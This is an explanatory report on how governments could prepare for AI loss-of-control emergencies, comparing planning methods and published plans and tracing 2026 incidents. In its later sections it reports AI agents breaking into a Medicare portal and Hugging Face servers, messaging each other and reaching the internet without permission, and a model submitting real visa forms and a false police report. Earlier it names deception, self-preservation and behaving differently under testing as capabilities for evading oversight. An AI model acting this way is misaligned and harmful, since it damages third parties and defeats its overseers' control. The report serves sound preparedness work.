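# How governments plan for technological threats before damage is visible

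## What an emergency is when no damage can be seen

Emergency management is the work governments do to prepare for and get through events too big for everyday services, such as floods, epidemics, explosions and terrorist attacks. Officials usually describe it as a cycle. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) lists four phases set out in Chinese law: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. *The Amber Book* (2025), the UK government's manual for managing crises in central government, has eight stages, mostly because it divides the early work more finely and adds steps for checking the plan and learning lessons.

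The cycle assumes that people can tell when to stop watching and start acting. They can with a flood, but they may not be able to with a new technology that may be dangerous but has so far hurt nobody. Artificial intelligence is the pressing example. On 12 October 2026, after several AI companies had disclosed that their systems broke into outside computers, the Cabinet Office announced work on how to respond to incidents of this kind (*Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). It said the work was needed because a major incident could play out "quicker and wider" than those that governments designed their emergency arrangements to handle.

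### How a flood becomes an emergency

In the United States, a state governor who wants federal help after a flood normally starts with a damage assessment. Federal and state officials jointly estimate the extent of the damage, its effect on people and public buildings, and the aid needed. The Federal Emergency Management Agency then divides the estimated cost of public assistance by the state's population and compares the result with a per-head figure that it adjusts each year for inflation, according to its guide *How a Disaster Gets Declared*. Only the president can declare a major disaster, and only if a natural event, or a fire, flood or explosion of any cause, has done more damage than the state can handle. An AI system copying itself from one data centre to another would not qualify unless it led to a fire, flood or explosion that did that much damage.

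American law lets the president declare an emergency, a lesser category than a major disaster, to "lessen or avert the threat of a catastrophe". A governor can request the declaration before any damage occurs, for example when a hurricane is approaching. The help provided before impact typically consists of staff, equipment, supplies and evacuation. It serves people in the path of a known hazard, but does nothing to stop the hazard or to find out whether one exists.

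Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 defines an emergency more broadly, as an event or situation that "causes or may cause" serious damage to human welfare, to the environment or, where war or terrorism is the source, to national security. In the Amber Book, the UK government accepts that its crisis system has work to do before damage occurs. It calls crises that give days, weeks or months of notice "rising tide" crises. Its examples all involve something that people can already count or measure: an outbreak of infectious disease in another country, a supplier of critical public services showing signs of insolvency, and severe weather forecast for next week.

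The difficulty comes next, when officials decide how high in government to take the matter. Local services handle most British emergencies. The next level up is a single government department, and above that is COBR, where the prime minister or another minister chairs crisis meetings in the Cabinet Office. The guiding thresholds for moving up are based largely on an event's consequences: how many sectors it affects, whether it affects the whole country, and how badly it disrupts daily life. For government press officers, the Government Communication Service's crisis communications operating model similarly sets the level of activation by severity and scope, with local flooding and rail accidents at the lowest level.

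Serious consequences are not always required. A rare event far outside existing planning assumptions can justify convening COBR, and so can the context of an event. For example, evidence that a hostile state is interfering with a general election could go straight to the centre of government before there is any damage to show. British ministers may therefore meet over evidence alone. But an official with a worrying email from an AI company has to argue for a particular level of emergency, which would be much quicker to identify from a flood map.

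### Loss of control and the words around it

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools, such as a web browser or a programming console, and little human supervision. Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts outside human oversight and people cannot readily regain control of it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the research organisation Apollo Research, reviewed existing definitions and found no agreement on whether control can be regained once lost. Several expert statements require that there be no clear path to regaining it, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI leaves recovery possible. A US Senate bill sets a much lower threshold and would include a system that merely "operates beyond the scope intended" by its designers.

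They distinguish degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and can be contained only with difficulty, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and at its worst means human extinction. They placed twelve scenarios from the literature along two axes, severity and persistence, using economic impact as a stand-in for both, and they warn that none of the boundaries is exact. The scheme helps in comparing scenarios, but it is less useful during an emergency because severity and persistence describe how an event turns out, which the official with the email does not yet know.

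US agencies have instead tried defining the event by the AI agent's conduct. On 16 October 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued voluntary practices for organisations that train and test agents. Its partners were the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies use the term "SI control incident", where SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. Such an incident occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits, security measures or human oversight its operator imposed, even if nothing breaks. By contrast, when CISA held its first AI exercise in June 2024, an incident had to be "significant enough to cause disruption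 to the system's behavior", SecurityWeek reported.

The new definition excludes events in which an attacker has hidden instructions in the material an agent reads, because the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed. This is awkward in practice, since whoever takes the first phone call will rarely know which kind of event it is.

In ordinary use, a near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. The agencies define it more loosely, as an event that fell short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Since a control incident requires no damage, a near miss in this sense can be two steps away from anyone getting hurt.

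Three more terms come from general emergency planning. A trigger is a condition agreed in advance that starts a named action, such as a notification or a meeting. One example is a river passing a marked height. In *From Crisis to Control*, Neilon (2024) suggests that an AI company could use unusual patterns of use or outside reports of misuse as triggers. The lead agency is the department assigned to run the response to a given kind of emergency. In Britain, the Treasury leads the response to disruption of critical financial services, while for floods one department leads the response and another the recovery. Where the lead is unclear, the Cabinet Office advises the prime minister's office on which department to choose and coordinates in the meantime. A false alarm is a warning that leads to action against a threat that turns out not to exist.

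### Capability, suspicion and harm

Much confusion about AI emergencies comes from running together three different states of affairs.

A dangerous capability is something a system could do. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research institute RAND, lists deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication as abilities that might let a model evade oversight. Like a tank of chlorine at a waterworks, such a capability may justify rules, inspections and a plan, but officials can prepare these at government's normal pace.

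When dangerous behaviour is suspected, by contrast, somebody has evidence that a particular system did something nobody told it to do, but does not yet know why, how far it got or whether it is still going. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, gave a mild example in a speech that LBC reported in *AI minister insists humans must remain in control of machines*. An OpenAI agent with a benign task, looking up public spending on medicines, met restrictions on an Australian government website and found another way in. The Australian government was not aware of the agent reaching any personal medical records and had no evidence of wider compromise.

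Harm needs little explanation when the power is off, payments have frozen, or a hospital cannot open its files. Governments can use their existing emergency arrangements to start dealing with the consequences before anyone has established the cause.

An official who treats every alarming test result as an event will raise frequent false alarms, while one who treats an event as just another test result will record it in a risk register and do nothing more. Waiting for the third state is also risky because, as Somani and colleagues argue, containment may fail if a system has gained significant control over resources before anyone detects it. If they are right, it is easiest to act in the middle state, when the evidence is thinnest.

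### Why suspicion is so hard to act on

A government can detect floods with its own river gauges, but Somani and colleagues found that detecting AI threats depends on developers' tests before release and their monitoring afterwards, with little independent checking. An organisation whose systems are broken into also has only part of the evidence. An executive of the security company Mitiga, writing in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, points out that when a vendor hosts an agent, the vendor keeps the record of the agent's steps, while the customer has the logs of the systems it touched. Mitiga has a commercial interest in the subject, but this division of evidence is clear. New reporting rules might not close the gap. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater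 safeguards in the face of advanced AI* that the reporting rules under consideration in Britain might bind only the operators of essential services and leave out the AI companies.

Even when evidence arrives, experts may interpret it differently. Hydrologists disagree about how high a flood will rise, but they agree on what the hazard is. For AI, the RAND team found no consensus on which capabilities could lead to loss of control or which warning signs are best, and no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. The team adds that models may behave differently when tested. Investigators cannot always resolve the disagreement by rerunning the event, because an AI system may give different outputs under similar conditions. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that this problem came up at a NIST workshop of more than 400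 participants.

Emergency procedures may also be too slow for agent failures. Before COBR meets, its staff receive a notification, judge the scale and severity of the incident, alert departments and set up a daily rhythm of work. That pace suits storms, but participants at the same workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react. NIST concluded that the usual response cycle "may fracture", according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The word "wider" in the British phrase also has a technical basis, because an agent may have access to many connected services, so cutting off one machine may not stop it. These warnings are still forecasts. The delay on record in the Australian case was slow notification, a much older problem. By the Mitiga executive's account, OpenAI took 84 days to notify the country.

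The last difficulty appears only after someone has acted. If officials persuade a company to shut an agent down and nothing happens, they may have prevented a disaster, or none may have been coming. Planners call the general problem the preparedness paradox. FEMA faces a milder form of it when flood defences hold damage below its per-head figure, and it gives the state credit for those defences. It can do so because the storm still came, and engineers can estimate what the water would have done without them. When an agent is stopped, there is no comparable event to measure. The American practices of preserving the model and its logs and replaying the agent's steps against stronger controls offer a partial remedy. They can establish what the agent did, but investigators can still only guess what it would have done next.

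### The case against the premise

Many computer scientists consider the warnings about AI overinflated, Sanger and Volz report in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* (New York Times, September 2026). When a reporter asked President Trump whether he worried about AI causing human extinction, he said he did not and that he worried about losing the race to China. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, called one engineer's public warning part of a media operation to frighten people into accepting onerous regulation. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, blamed the cybersecurity industry for the new round of fear.

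Nearly everyone in this dispute has something to sell, so arguments about motive settle little. The sceptics are more persuasive when they point out that several of the 2026 incidents have mundane explanations. In Anthropic's case, test machines had a live internet connection because of a misunderstanding with an outside evaluator. That sounds like bad engineering, which we already have ways to fix. Bernard Montel of the security company Tenable told TechRadar, in *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister*, that calling agents "rogue" is a dangerous way of deflecting blame. On this view, an emergency plan for runaway machines exaggerates what the technology can do and excuses the companies that make it.

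The worry about overreach is stronger still. If loss of control can mean any system working beyond its intended scope, it includes many ordinary software faults, and a government that ties emergency powers to the term could halt a lawful product on suspicion. Businesses would lose revenue immediately, and the Trump administration argues that the United States would lose ground to China. The lack of proof that makes planning difficult would also protect officials who overreacted, since they could count the absence of damage as success and never be shown wrong. Stix and colleagues, who take the threat seriously, share part of this concern. They write that loose definitions encourage false alarms and make people sceptical of real loss of control.

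These objections apply much more to what a plan allows than to whether to have one. Planning for an event does not require predicting that it will happen. The Tom's Hardware article *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* reports that OpenAI, which rehearses such scenarios, told Axios they are "not treated as inevitable". The article also predicts that Congress would probably try to slow or shut down AI development after a major incident. Someone who fears overreach has more reason to fear the week after such an incident than a plan written beforehand, when lawyers and critics have time to argue over the triggers and the limits on power.

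## Writing the plan from scenarios and capabilities

Emergency planners usually list things that might go wrong, estimate how likely and how bad each would be, and prepare most for those that score high on both. Britain's National Security Risk Assessment, which underlies the country's public risk register, works this way. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that the assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years away, as well as any risk that assessors put below a one-in-100,000-year likelihood. An AI system escaping human control is hard to enter on such a list because experts' forecasts of AI progress differ by orders of magnitude, so ministers have little reason to trust a planner's estimate of its likelihood.

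Even a good ranking of risks may not help much if the plan gets an important detail wrong. Pandemic influenza headed the British risk register from 2008 to 2020. The pandemic that came was caused by a coronavirus that people could pass on without symptoms, and the influenza preparations had not allowed for that.

### Starting from a story

Governments can plan without a forecast by writing a plausible scenario and asking, at each step, who in government would notice and what they could do. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to the US federal government. For each of three threats, it describes a scenario, how officials could detect the threat, how they could prevent or respond to it, and where the gaps are. The threats are loss of control, a foreign actor stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model), and users getting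 round a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons.

In their loss-of-control story, a company uses its newest model to automate AI research. The previous generation had made research two to three times faster, and the new one seems to make it ten times faster. Tests suggest that the model can almost deceive the scientists overseeing it and can find holes in the software that confines it. It generally behaves like a helpful assistant, but the testers doubt they could tell if it were lying. Managers continue because they fear a less cautious competitor. Some employees are alarmed but do not know which official to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously.

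That last detail shows how a story can reveal a practical need, such as a government phone number, that a chart of likelihood and impact would miss. Wasil and colleagues recommended a hotline staffed by people who can recognise an AI emergency. They also proposed regular interviews with developers' employees, inspectors based inside the companies, a federal preparedness unit, agreed triggers for response plans, and drills. Most of these ideas reappear in later plans.

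The weakness of planning from one story is that the planner also accepts its order of events. The 2024 story assumes, among other things, that progress could accelerate sharply once AI systems do AI research. Wasil and colleagues were open about their assumptions and called the scenarios illustrative. But when Anthropic's agents reached outside computers in 2026, no runaway research had come first. An official waiting for the story's events in order would have been watching for the wrong events, though the hotline would still have been useful.

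### Starting from what a government must be able to do

Capability-based planning turns that observation into a method. Planners collect many different scenarios, work out what each would require of the government, and build the functions that recur across them. US defence planners have used the approach since the early 2000s. In August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues, a team of five working without direct funding, applied it to AI.

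The team gathered scenarios for variety, without regard to likelihood. They covered four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, AI combined with biology, and AI combined with cyberattack. For each class they chose three questions with two possible answers each, and looked for a scenario to match every combination of answers. For loss of control, they asked whether a few actors or many have the capability, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI systems have begun to improve themselves. Three questions give 2³ = 8 combinations, so the four classes have 32 slots. When several scenarios fitted a slot, the team kept the most severe. The final library seems to be slightly smaller, since the paper lists 28 scenarios in one place and 29 in another.

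A committee left to itself tends to collect whatever its members already worry about. The grid does not solve this problem, because somebody still has to choose the questions, but it lets critics see those questions and propose others.

The next step is to derive functions. The team listed 65 capabilities, each an action paired with something to act on, such as containing a deployed AI system. Suppose an unreleased model copies itself to rented cloud servers. Planners can ask who would detect this today, which agency would be responsible, whom it should consult, and what legal powers it would need to stop the model. The answers are the same whether the chance of the event is one in ten or one in a million.

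Raters then compare each capability with each scenario. They first answer three yes-or-no questions:

- Does the scenario create a need for the capability?
- Could a competent government put it together on the spot, in the time available?
- Would the response fail without it, because nothing else could do the job?

Raters also score, from 1 to 3, how much the capability would help and how much damage using it would do. Timing affects all of these ratings, so raters step through the scenario and stop at the first point where the capability is needed, a government acting in good faith would know to act, and the action could still reach its target. Acting early tends to work better and cost less, but it leaves less time to improvise.

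One way to turn the ratings into priorities is to look for "no-regret" capabilities, which are supposed to be useful in any future and never backfire. A capability's no-regret score is the number of scenarios that need it and in which it scores at least 2 for effectiveness and at most 2 for side effects. A capability can therefore score well and still do serious harm in a few scenarios, so "low-regret" would be a more accurate name.

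The other idea is a scenario's binding set, which contains every capability that the scenario needs, that would be at least partly effective, and that has no substitute. If any of these is missing, the response fails. The smallest binding sets are worth finding because a government can complete a whole response by building only a few capabilities.

### An illustration with three scenarios

The following example uses made-up ratings. In the first scenario, an agent gets out of a developer's test and copies itself to rented cloud servers. In the second, criminals steal a model and use it to attack hospital networks. In the third, AI software that defends the power grid begins to ignore attacks, and operators cannot switch it off without exposing the grid. This scenario is adapted from *Building AI Surge Capacity*, an Institute for Law & AI report on how the US government could bring in specialists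 during a crisis.

| Function | Escaped agent | Stolen model | Faulty grid software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive and check a developer's report | Essential | Helpful | Helpful |
| Bring departments together under a lead agency | Essential | Essential | Essential |
| Bring in cleared AI specialists within days | Essential | Helpful | Essential |
| Find and cut off rented computing power | Essential | Helpful | Not needed |
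| Keep vital services running without the affected systems | Not needed | Essential | Essential |
| Coordinate with allied governments | Helpful | Helpful | Not needed |

If officials funded only the functions that the most scenarios call for, they could not complete any of the responses. They would choose the first three functions, which are useful in all three scenarios, but responding to the escaped agent also requires someone to cut off its computing power, and the other two scenarios require hospitals or the grid to keep working without their usual systems.

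The binding sets suggest a different order of investment. The stolen model has the smallest set, with only two functions, bringing departments together and keeping services running. Adding specialists completes the response to the faulty grid software, so three investments let the government handle two of the three scenarios. To handle the escaped agent as well, it must add both the reporting function and the power to cut off computing.

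Cost would change this order in practice. A duty officer who can take a developer's call costs very little, so there is no reason to delay that function. The order also depends on the ratings. Coordination with allies comes last here only because the table never marks it essential, whereas the 2026 pilot put international action near the top.

### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues rated only 13 of their 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating themselves. They present the results as a demonstration of the method and say the rankings are tentative.

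Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under almost every decision rule the team tried. If that result holds with more raters, ministers who disagree about the likelihood of disaster could still agree on what to build first. The one exception among the rules counted only capabilities that would change the outcome of the crisis. Good coordination helps in almost every scenario but rarely stops a crisis by itself, so mobilising institutions qualified in just 4% of scenarios under this rule, while containing a deployed AI system qualified in 32%.

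Loss of control looked the hardest to prepare for. In some of those scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities had no substitute, so a government with most of them might still fail. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 36% for cyberattack, where existing institutions can do some of the work. The capabilities required only in the very worst scenarios all involved containing computing power, models, deployed systems or infrastructure.

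The figure of 12 out of 13 deserves some suspicion, because the same small team chose the scenarios, preferred the severe ones, and then judged which capabilities each required. Someone imagining an extreme escape will judge most capabilities indispensable. Outside experts might disagree, but asking them would take a lot of work, because 65 capabilities across 28 scenarios make 1,820 pairings, even with only one rater for each. The team tried using language models as raters, but says planners would have to validate them against experts first.

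The drawback of leaving out likelihood is that an improbable threat can influence the result as much as a probable one. If four classes of threat contribute equal numbers of scenarios, each has a quarter of the influence. The method also assumes a generic competent government and doesn't include an assessment of any real government's capabilities. Planners learn what to keep ready, but the method supplies no triggers, so they still have to decide when to use it.

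### How the published plans compare

Several organisations have written parts of a plan, mostly as advice to governments. They differ on what the hard part is.

In a RAND report, Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for declaring a loss-of-control emergency. They recommend that developers write and rehearse escalation protocols, and that governments consider mandatory reporting, protect employees who disclose dangers, and track computing resources. These recommendations cover most of what a response would need, but they divide the work among broad groups such as "government stakeholders" without specifying whom a minister should call.

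In their playbook for Apollo Research, Stix and colleagues argue that nobody yet understands well enough which abilities lead to loss of control, so officials should concentrate on what they can observe: where people use an AI system, which tools and resources it can reach, and what it has permission to do. For example, an assistant that can only read a hospital's appointment list needs less watching than one that can rewrite it. They focus mainly on prevention and call for emergency plans but don't draft one. An earlier proposal by Apollo Research (2025) covers the response. A developer would notify the relevant agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and that agency would coordinate containment across government where suitable.

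*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, goes furthest in specifying who should be in charge. It proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, lead the federal government's work on AI risks. The National Security Council and the White House science office would run a working group alongside it. CNAS also wants contingency plans for particular scenarios, so that policymakers can act quickly, and regular tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through their decisions in a fictional crisis.

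China's documents come from the state's own planning system. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security with earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area for monitoring and prevention. In September 2025 TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, issued emergency guidelines for companies that provide generative AI services. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and follow the four phases that Chinese law uses for other emergencies. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* argues that Chinese rules still deal mainly with harmful content and security faults, and that measures against catastrophe are underdeveloped. It proposes adding tests for dangerous capabilities, safeguards that developers commit to in advance, and monitoring by computing providers for AI systems that copy themselves.

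| Plan | Scenario | Owner | Trigger | Staff | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somani and colleagues | Loss of control | Tasks divided among governments, developers and others | No agreed threshold; developers to write protocols | Developers, researchers and AI safety institutes | Developers' training exercises |
| Stix and colleagues, with Apollo Research | Degrees of loss of control; misuse | One agency, not named | Discovery of an incident, with notice in 24 hours | Teams from across government | Tests of AI systems before release |
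| CNAS | Several AI risks, including loss of control | CAISI, beside a White House working group | Left to contingency plans | A better-funded CAISI, with industry experts | Regular tabletop exercises |
| China's TC260 guidelines | Ten categories of incident | Service providers, for their own response | Four levels of severity | Providers' own staff | Providers review their response afterwards |

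Apollo's 24-hour notice is the most usable trigger in the table because a developer can tell when the 24 hours begin. It does not settle what the government should do once notified. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* reports that participants faced this problem. They had no agreed thresholds for a national crisis, so they spent their time debating what they were facing.

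The US government has at least the beginning of a plan in the incident response section of its AI Action Plan, which the White House released in July 2025. The section calls for adding AI failures to the procedures that public bodies and companies already use, to limit damage to critical services. NIST is to work with industry on standards, response frameworks and equipment for response teams, such as "fly-away kits" that they can take to the scene.

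Ten months later NIST was still defining the problem. In *AI Incident Management*, slides for a workshop on 14 May 2026, Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed two categories, with a line of work planned for each: attacks on AI systems, and incidents in which the misuse or malfunction of AI caused harm. An agent that escaped from a test without damaging anything would not have fitted easily into either. The definition of a control incident that NIST and its partner agencies published that October solved much of this problem. But a definition only establishes which events to count, and officials still need an organisation to respond to them.

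Other countries have similar gaps. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. It also found marked weaknesses in emergency response, reviews after incidents and cross-border exercises. The assessment used only public information available by the end of August 2026, so it would have missed any secret plan, though such a plan is of limited use if the developer who has to make the first call does not know about it.

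### When nobody owns the plan

In 2024 Wasil and colleagues warned that AI emergencies could cut across departments and asked the federal government to clarify each agency's responsibilities. The response to Anthropic's release of its Mythos model in 2026 suggests that the government had not done so. According to the Institute for Progress, a think tank, the White House hastily set up a task force in the days after the release. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve summoned bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later CISA, the agency that defends critical infrastructure, still had no access to the model.

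Britain's National Capabilities Assessment could prevent this kind of scramble. It tests 23 response capabilities across government, and in 2026 the Cabinet Office led it with support from the Government Office for Science. But in August, before the Cabinet Office announced its new work on AI incidents, Mengesha and colleagues found no body responsible for working out which capabilities an AI emergency would require. They also noted that the risk register treated AI as a chronic risk, one that builds up over time, so the assessment was the only British process under way to prepare for a sudden AI crisis.

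Their remedy is to choose a lead institution for each class of crisis in advance, which requires almost no resources. But officials may not know the class when the first call comes, and if the plan assigns accidents to one institution and attacks to another, the two may argue over who leads. A safer plan would name a default lead for the first hours and authorize it to hand the case over once the cause is clearer.

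Expertise is a poor basis for choosing who should be in charge. CAISI may understand a model better than any other agency, but that does not give its staff authority over the Pentagon or the Treasury. To address this, CNAS would pair CAISI with a working group led from the White House. Such a plan would have to state which of the two decides when they disagree.

### When the specialists arrive too late

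CAISI is also small. It had slightly more than 20 staff when the Institute for Law & AI completed its study, which found that most American expertise in AI security was outside government. The institute worked through seven crisis scenarios, including a cyber-espionage agent that escapes from a test and a stolen model that hackers spread online. It concluded that the government would probably have to bring in outsiders within days or weeks.

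The existing procedures are far slower. Even the quicker methods of federal hiring routinely take three to six months. A Secret clearance usually takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to the most restricted intelligence takes at least six months and often close to a year or longer. If an emergency began on 1 March, a specialist hired by one of the quicker methods would start work between June and September. One who needed the higher clearance might not see the important evidence until the following spring. Interim clearances can save several months, but some agencies restrict them so heavily that the holder can do little useful work.

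Eligibility rules are a problem as well as speed. One federal scheme lets outside employers keep paying the experts they lend to the government, but it excludes for-profit companies, and so excludes AI developers. Another admits company staff but forbids them to do work that regular government employees already do. Many of the best candidates are not US citizens and cannot get a security clearance. Others own shares or options in AI companies, and the engineer who best understands a malfunctioning model may well own part of the company that built it. Federal criminal law bars government employees from work that would directly affect their own finances.

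The institute's most ambitious proposal is a national reserve corps of experts who are already vetted, train together and can leave their jobs at short notice. A cheaper version is to hire and vet people in advance on "zero-hour" terms, so they work only when called. The government could also sign contracts before it needs them. A suitable contract generally takes several months or more to set up, but officials can then place an order under it within weeks, or in one to two months at the slow end.

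These are sensible measures, but weeks are still too long for an agent that spreads in hours. Contractors also cannot take charge of federal employees, and an agency needs enough expertise of its own to judge contractors' advice. A reserve drawn largely from AI companies would repeat a problem from RAND's exercises, in which officials who relied on a developer's account of its own model could not confidently assess the risk. The government therefore needs a permanent team, which outside experts can supplement. The study does not show how large that team should be. Its estimates rest on interviews and public information, and it found no full list of cleared AI specialists, even inside government. The institute therefore recommends starting with an inventory of the people agencies already employ.

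### How a plan goes stale

In the mid-2000s the US government adopted 15 National Planning Scenarios and used them to decide which emergency capabilities the country needed. Twelve of the 15 concerned terrorism, which reflected the worries of the time. The Department of Homeland Security issued the resulting list of capabilities in 2007, and it was tilted towards the same threats. The method had worked as intended, but nobody replaced the scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues report that the scenarios kept shaping the list long after the dangers had changed.

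AI plans can go out of date much faster, sometimes because the government's staff and advisory bodies change before the threat does. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security hired about 50 people for a new AI Corps and had an advisory board that included leaders of the AI industry. The department disbanded the board in March 2025, and a number of the recruits had left by the time of the Institute for Law & AI study. A plan written in 2024 that relied on either would have needed rewriting within a year or so, even if the technology had not changed.

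An annual review might not catch such changes until eleven months after they happen. Mengesha and colleagues propose reopening the scenarios and ratings whenever conditions reach signposts that planners have agreed on beforehand. They don't specify which signposts to use. Reasonable candidates would be an incident that matches none of the existing scenarios, a test showing that a model can do something the plan assumes it cannot, or the closure of an office that the plan tells people to call.

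## Getting the first signal to government

Each of these plans starts with a message that someone outside government has to send. Several such messages went out in 2026, most of them late. The most complete record is from Australia, where news of a breach took three months to get from a developer's computers to the prime minister's office.

### An email about Medicare

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved data that was not public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* traces what happened next through almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government released to parliament in November.

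OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. Four weeks later, at 2.42 am on 10 September, Australian time, the team emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The team described what the model had reached, said it had found no sign of access to patient records and offered a briefing. But it had sent the email to an address where members of the public report security flaws, and nobody at the agency noticed it that day.

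Staff found the email on the afternoon of Friday 11 September, during a daily sweep of the inbox. They started checking it on Monday. On Tuesday they confirmed the flaw, rated the incident "low" in impact, told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber-intelligence agency, and took the portal offline. The agency's security chief briefed the advisers of the minister, Katy Gallagher, on Thursday. She asked for an urgent meeting and held it on Friday. Her office told the office of the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, on Saturday 19 September. He made the breach public on 23 September, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

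Up to 54 days therefore passed before OpenAI recorded the incident, then 29 before it sent the email, then nine inside government. (The usual total of 84 days to the email runs from an American date to an Australian one. By either country's clock it was 83.)

The nine days look worse than they were. Staff at Services Australia verified the report, called in specialists and closed the portal, as a cyber plan would require. Their rating was also a fair description of the data. But the email had reached people whose job was to fix a website, so they treated it as a website fault. Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach only on the Saturday, after someone in the minister's office texted to ask whether the agency had engaged the institute. An AI specialist might have asked much earlier where else the agents had been. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian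 inquiry* reports that OpenAI has since confirmed access to data in at least five Australian government websites.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained the company's part of the delay to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to anyone affected. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes his testimony that staff had also seen the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical people to tell. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the company had learned it was "better to inform, even with partial information".

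Kwon also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. The government depended on a company to report itself, and any rule about reporting has to allow for that.

### Warnings that stayed inside the company

By contrast, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, noticed the July attack on it before the developer did, although the developer had received warnings for weeks.

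According to OpenAI's technical report on the attack, an internal team noticed around 26 May that test agents were leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to a cybersecurity test and advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after a service the agents were using had crashed, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of it. They took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials, and testing resumed on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand what the messages between agents meant.

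AI agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, took some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. The research institute METR later estimated that roughly 700 agents attacked over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. The company had determined that an autonomous agent system was behind the intrusion and had reported it to law enforcement, but it did not know which model powered the agents. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, while following up a separate alert, OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced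 two of them during its own response, so the companies realised they were probably investigating the same event. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

For those four days, an official reading the Hugging Face disclosure could not have known whether the attacker was a criminal gang, a foreign intelligence service or an American company's test, and the company that could have identified the attacker did not know it was involved.

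OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. It has since adopted something close to a proper trigger. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, the system must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and work pauses automatically if nobody resolves it. This would have helped on 27 June only if the staff who looked at the alert had not called it resolved.

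Other developers then reviewed their own records. Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's disclosure of 30 July concerned three organisations and tests dating back to April.

Anthropic reported more incidents in October. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a model that was meant to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that instead. It filed one incomplete application in May and 19 in August, none of which the department processed. According to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, a model had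 also sent Philadelphia police a false report of a killing, and Anthropic detected these incidents in late September.

| Incident | Began | Developer noticed | Affected party or government learned | Became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 23 September |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July, with warning signs from May | 20 July | Hugging Face found it unaided before 16 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
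| Visa forms (Anthropic) | May and August | Late September | 8 October | 9 October |
| New South Wales government (OpenAI) | About the end of September | Through live monitoring | Within 48 hours | By 6 October |

The last row is encouraging. By then OpenAI was monitoring training runs as they happened, with an alarm for unexpected contact with the internet, and Kwon credited this monitoring for the speed. In the Medicare and visa cases, the longest wait came before the developer knew it had anything to report. Monitoring would have shortened that wait, but a stricter notification deadline would not.

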